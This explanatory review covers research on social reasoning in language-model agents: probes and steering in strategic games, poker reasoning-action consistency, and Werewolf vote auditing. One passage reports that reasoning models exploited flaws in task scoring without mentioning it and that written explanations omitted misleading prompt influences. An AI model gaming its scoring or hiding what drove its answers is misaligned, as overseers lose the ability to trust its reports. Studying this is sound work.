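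Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replies that this experiment is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism, and suggests testing whether animals look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of whether they predict behaviour. According to Roche, the philosopher Robert Lurz argues that the problem has no solution for some mental states, such as simply seeing something. For other states, Lurz and Carla Krachun designed an experiment with a competitor who always takes the larger of two grapes. It tests whether a chimpanzee that knows a grape only looks larger expects the competitor to be fooled. Roche objects that the chimpanzee could predict the choice from "it looks larger to me" and the direction of the competitor's gaze, without attributing any experience to the competitor.

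The argument applies to language models too. Their training text contains many descriptions of what people do when they haven't seen something, so very few cues are new to them. Andrews's suggestion is also harder to use with models, because they can write a plausible explanation of almost any behaviour. However, an experimenter can invent cues. An agent might learn that messages arrive blank when it reads them through a tool called "vosk" but not through one called "telm". It would then choose which of two teammates should receive an urgent warning, one who uses vosk or one who uses telm. Choosing the telm user would show that the agent can apply its own experience to others. It wouldn't answer Roche's objection, because the agent could make that choice knowing only that vosk makes messages blank.

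### Predicting others and adapting to them

An agent that can answer questions about others may not act on the answers. Riemer and colleagues, in *Position* (2024), distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what other agents will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to choose suitable actions in response. For example, an agent facing a Rock-Paper-Scissors opponent who always plays rock shows literal theory of mind by predicting rock and functional theory of mind by playing paper. They report simple cases in which prominent open models predict others well but don't adapt to them, and argue that existing benchmarks are broken because they measure only prediction.

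This is a good reason to score actions as well as answers, but it doesn't rule out behaviour-reading. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can adapt to others without an explicit model of their minds. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an agent can learn to play paper just by repeating what has won.

### Reading a model's activations

Researchers can inspect every intermediate step of a language model's computation, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called an internal probe, to read a fact from these numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used probes to test whether models that play badly lack information about their opponents or fail to use it. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3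 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three types of game.

| Game | What the agent sees | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated matrix games with two moves, A and B | The payoffs and up to 30 earlier rounds | How often the opponent plays A |
| Simplified poker with three players and 20 cards | Its own card and all the bets | An opponent's card |
| Chameleon with four players | The clues | Who the Chameleon is, or the secret word |

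The researchers trained the probes on activations from the last word of the prompt, just before the model chose its move, and tested them on games not used in training. They also asked each model directly for the same hidden fact. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of the five comparisons. One of those four concerned a matrix game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

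Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models have more accurate beliefs than they report. But part of the difference may come from training, because the probes were trained on many games labelled with the right answers, while the models gave their stated answers without such training. The probes were less accurate than the stated answers only on the secret word, which was also the only comparison where the probe had no such training. There, the probe compared the activations with the model's own representation of each candidate word.

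The probes did worse when the inference had more steps. When the prompt listed two possible opponents and how often each played A, probes on the larger models identified the right opponent more than 75 per cent of the time. If each opponent also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. Accuracy was sometimes close to chance when the models had to work out each opponent's strategy from its payoffs.

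### Drift from Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule specifies how far each new observation should change a belief. For two possible types of opponent, the rule is

change in log odds = log [*P*(move | type 1) / *P*(move | type 2)]

In one of the prompts, a type 1 opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and a type 2 opponent with probability 0.63. If both types seem equally likely at first and the opponent then plays A, the probability of type 1 should fall from 50 per cent to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.63), or about 31 per cent. A model that makes only half the correct change in log odds would put it at 40 per cent.

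Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the decoded beliefs with those that Bayes' rule requires. In early rounds of the matrix games, Llama's changes were about the right size. Later they became too small, and by round 10 their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and Chameleon this happened by the third turn. The models' stated beliefs also drifted, from a lower starting point.

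The researchers warn that an agent which underreacts late in a game may hold on to outdated beliefs. A simpler explanation for the shrinking changes may be that the activations mostly track the share of rounds in which the opponent has played A, since each new move changes that share by less than the one before. Such a model would still be learning from every move, but it wouldn't be adding up the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

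### Good information and bad moves

To measure how well models use this information, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best move against the opponent strategy decoded by the probe and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own move. The calculated move had the higher expected payoff in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama, acting on the decoded belief would have given 96.2 per cent of the improvement available from knowing the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and perfect play.

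A model can therefore make a bad move even when it holds accurate information internally. The same may be true of votes. In Chameleon, the probes identified the Chameleon more accurately than the models did when asked, so a vote for the wrong player doesn't show that the model missed the clues. But the researchers measured the payoff gap only in the matrix games, so the 95 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to Chameleon or poker.

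The figure also includes errors that don't come from failing to use beliefs about the opponent. The researchers drew each payoff at random from the same range, so about half of all games have a dominant move, which pays more whatever the opponent does. In the paper's example prompt, B is dominant: it earns 9.6 where A earns 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 where A earns 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A player that chooses A there has failed to compare four numbers, which doesn't require a belief about the opponent. Reporting the games without a dominant move separately would show how much of the gap involves social reasoning.

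Much of the bad play came from a bias towards the label A. When A was the best move, the models often chose it with a probability above 0.9, but they were much less reliable when the best move was B. After the researchers swapped the order of the options, the models still preferred A, even though it was no longer listed first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt partly corrected this bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

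### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

A fact that a probe can decode isn't necessarily a belief that the model acts on. For example, Llama's activations in round 15 still contained the opponent's move from round 1, but that doesn't show that the move affected what Llama did next. A probe might also be computing the answer itself from raw details of the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues ran several controls for this possibility.

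The researchers trained an equally simple classifier on the payoffs and past moves instead of the activations. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A, a task that requires little more than counting. It was no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium or the opponent's type, so for these the model must have transformed the information in the prompt. More complex probes also lost accuracy as the number of steps grew, which makes it unlikely that the simple probes had missed a more complicated representation. Another method, which penalises probes that need many examples to learn, gave results consistent with the main ones, as did tests with other labels, a business setting, and models without the usual instruction training. Running the probes on an untrained copy of each network would be a useful further check, because even random transformations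 of a prompt can make some facts easier to decode.

These controls test whether the activations contain the information, so the researchers used steering, which changes the activations directly, to test whether the model uses it. For example, they shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with an opponent that plays A more often, and checked whether the model's move became more like its move against a real opponent of that kind. In the matrix games this happened in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The result for gpt-oss in poker was around chance, as were the results in Chameleon, where the probe for the secret word was already weak.

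Steering may have had little effect because the models make little use of the belief, or because they store it in a form that the probe only partly captures. Sobotka and colleagues argue that either case shows a gap between belief and action, since accurate information was available and the model didn't use it. This is a fair claim about information, but it is weaker support for the claim that the model believed one thing and did another. The researchers say that they don't mean "belief" in the psychologist's sense.

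Models can also choose good moves without a decodable belief. When the models had to work out the opponent's type from payoffs, the type was hardest to decode, yet Llama chose the best move 94 per cent of the time and Qwen3 86 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and payoffs without representing a type. If so, they were behaviour-reading in Povinelli and Vonk's sense, though an analyst who saw only the moves would probably have concluded that they understood their opponent.

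Newer models do better on the measures that don't need access to activations. Acting on its own stated belief would have improved GPT-5.4 mini's payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two moves, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the bias towards a letter.

### From reasoning to conclusion to action

When a model writes out its reasoning, an analyst can check whether the stated conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separated these steps in Texas Hold'em poker. A program estimated each hand's equity (its chance of winning) and compared it with the pot odds, the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in.

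The action nearly always matched the conclusion when the model had to state its decision on a labelled line.

| Model | Mismatches, decision inferred from free text | Mismatches, decision on a labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The free-text method searched for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. Models often mention several options before choosing, so the method frequently picked the wrong option. A researcher who relied on it would have concluded that about a quarter of decisions contradicted the model's reasoning. The low rates in the last column show that models carry out what they have just announced, but not that the reasoning before the announcement led to it.

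For the earlier step, Wang had the models write down their estimates of equity and pot odds, a rule for choosing, and a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one case Haiku estimated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. It should have raised under the rule, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of the 653 wrong decisions by Haiku that Wang could classify, 37.8 per cent came from bad estimates, 33.4 per cent came from misapplying the rule, and 28.8 per cent were close decisions. DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 8.4 per cent of its classifiable errors.

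When Haiku misapplied the rule, it was too cautious 99.5 per cent of the time. Wang argues that a model that couldn't compare the numbers would make mistakes in both directions. But that depends on how often the rule recommends raising, since any departure from a raise is cautious. If nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero and the rule recommends raising with any hand that has more than a 5 per cent chance of winning, which few poker players would do. Haiku may sometimes have been applying sensible poker knowledge instead of the crude rule that the prompt had told it to copy out. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions, so at least some of them were choices rather than arithmetic errors.

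### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Written reasoning can also leave out what drove an answer. Wang cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which misleading features of a prompt swayed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites later work on models trained to reason before answering. These models rarely mentioned that they were exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring, at least when they could do so without writing anything down. The same work found that models sometimes do report such influences, so the text is useful but incomplete evidence of their reasoning.

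Changing an agent's written reasoning gives better evidence of whether it affects behaviour than reading it does. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. In the Werewolf example, an experimenter could edit the agent's reasoning so that it attributes the contradiction to player 5, then let the agent continue. If the agent still votes against player 3, that part of the reasoning probably didn't determine the vote. Written reasoning is more likely to matter when the problem is too hard to solve without it.

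### Auditing votes against a belief baseline

Analysts can also compare an agent's votes with beliefs that software calculates from the same evidence. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine-player Werewolf, with three werewolves per game, in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. For every agent, a program estimated how likely each other player was to have each role. It updated these estimates after claims, votes and deaths, using only what that agent could see and weights that the researchers had set by hand.

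When an agent acts against someone other than the program's top suspect, Gao and colleagues call this a deviation, and they distinguish three kinds.

| Deviation | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful | A villager ignores strong evidence against a werewolf and votes for an innocent player |
| Justified | The program has no clear suspect, and the agent notices something in the conversation that the program missed |
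| Strategic | A werewolf votes against its partner to look innocent |

These categories are useful for reading a trace, but the researchers haven't tested whether people or programs can apply them consistently. The outcome alone isn't enough to tell which category fits. For example, a villager who ignored the top suspect and hit a werewolf may have had a good reason or been lucky.

Gao and colleagues also tried showing the program's estimates to the agents, all of which ran the same DeepSeek model.

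| Who saw the estimates | Games the villagers' side won | Actions against the top suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.5% | – |
| Villagers' side only | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 31.3% | 9.2% |
| Everyone | 39.0% | 20.7% |

The villagers' side won almost twice as often when everyone saw the estimates, although the agents acted against the top suspect only about a fifth of the time. That rate is hard to interpret, partly because an agent choosing at random would match the top suspect 12.5 per cent of the time with eight other players alive and 25 per cent with four. The average also includes werewolves, who know who their partners are. Their top suspect is therefore usually a partner, and they have a strong reason not to vote for one. The villagers' side acted against the top suspect 37 per cent of the time. This figure is more informative, but agents might reach the same suspects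 without seeing the estimates, so the right baseline would be the agreement rate for agents that couldn't see them.

Giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the villagers' side more than giving them only to the villagers' side, though these were smaller sets of games. The opposite would be expected if the estimates helped by improving the reader's judgement, so Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. Instructing agents more firmly to follow the program's choice of top suspect raised agreement only from 25 to 28 per cent and didn't increase the villagers' wins. The researchers suggest that the program's estimates often didn't clearly single out one player, in which case ignoring its top suspect is not a mistake.

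### Two views of social reasoning

Some researchers hold that reliable, flexible behaviour is all that social reasoning requires. De Haan and colleagues explicitly treat a model that acts as if it had a skill as having it. The main argument for this view is that people also judge one another's social understanding from behaviour. The view still allows strict tests, since a model that passes a false-belief story but fails when the wording changes doesn't have the skill. De Haan and colleagues found that models trained to reason were consistently more robust to such changes, and attribute this to finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new kind of theory of mind.

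Varying the situation can also answer part of Povinelli and Vonk's argument. Suppose agent 3 explains the deadline to a teammate who joined late, to one who never received the message, and to one who opened an outdated file, but not to teammates who learned the date in some unusual way. A behaviour-reader would need a separate rule for each situation, while the rule "explain the deadline to teammates who don't know it" covers them all. Povinelli and Vonk accept that mental states could explain some imaginable data more simply, but they deny that this is true of the existing data on chimpanzees.

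The opposing view is that an agent reasons socially only if it internally represents what another agent knows or wants. For Povinelli and Vonk, an animal that represents only behaviour has no theory of mind, however successfully it acts. The two views differ widely on what deception requires. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports the argument that a deceiver must understand that others can hold false beliefs. Povinelli and Vonk argue that it needs to know only how its own behaviour affects what others do. Either account could describe a werewolf agent that lies successfully.

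The process matters because two processes can produce the same behaviour on every test so far and different behaviour on the next one. An agent with the rule "teammates who didn't receive the message don't know its contents" will be wrong about a teammate who has read the message in the sender's files. Defenders of the behavioural view can answer that a better test would reveal this difference in behaviour. But nobody can run every test, and evidence about the process helps to predict behaviour in untested cases.

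A model's failures can be as hard to interpret as its successes. Keller and Eisenmann describe an exchange about a story in which somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to recognise that the person could see the popcorn. Ullman took such errors as evidence against theory of mind in language models. Pi and colleagues found that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implies, which suggests that they came from missing knowledge about transparent bags rather than a failure to understand belief. Keller and Eisenmann also argue that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out cognition, since a simple training goal doesn't determine which processes develop to meet it.

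Strong evidence for the internal process would combine several of these methods. A probe would find the same representation of "agent 2 doesn't know the deadline" regardless of which cue produced it, and changing that representation would make agent 3 start or stop explaining. Sobotka and colleagues' steering experiments come closest, but their effects were weak.

### Which uses need only behaviour

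Many practical decisions don't depend on this dispute. A developer choosing between two models for a team needs to know which one passes on facts its teammates lack, in conditions like those the team will face. The same applies to comparing prompts or deciding whether the harness should force agents to disclose the information they have. Forecasting how often a group will fail at a familiar kind of task also requires only behavioural data. Tests with altered evidence, names and roles are enough for all of these purposes.

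Other uses need evidence about how an agent reasons. An investigator who relies on an agent's written reasons to explain an accident needs to know that those reasons affected what it did. Anyone who expects an agent to behave well in situations unlike the tests, or who compares its social understanding with a child's, also needs evidence about its reasoning. The right fix for a failure depends on its cause too. If an agent votes badly because it missed the evidence, a clearer summary of the discussion may help. If its activations already contain the right answer, the summary may change nothing, and it would make more sense to have the agent state its belief and let software calculate the best action from that belief.
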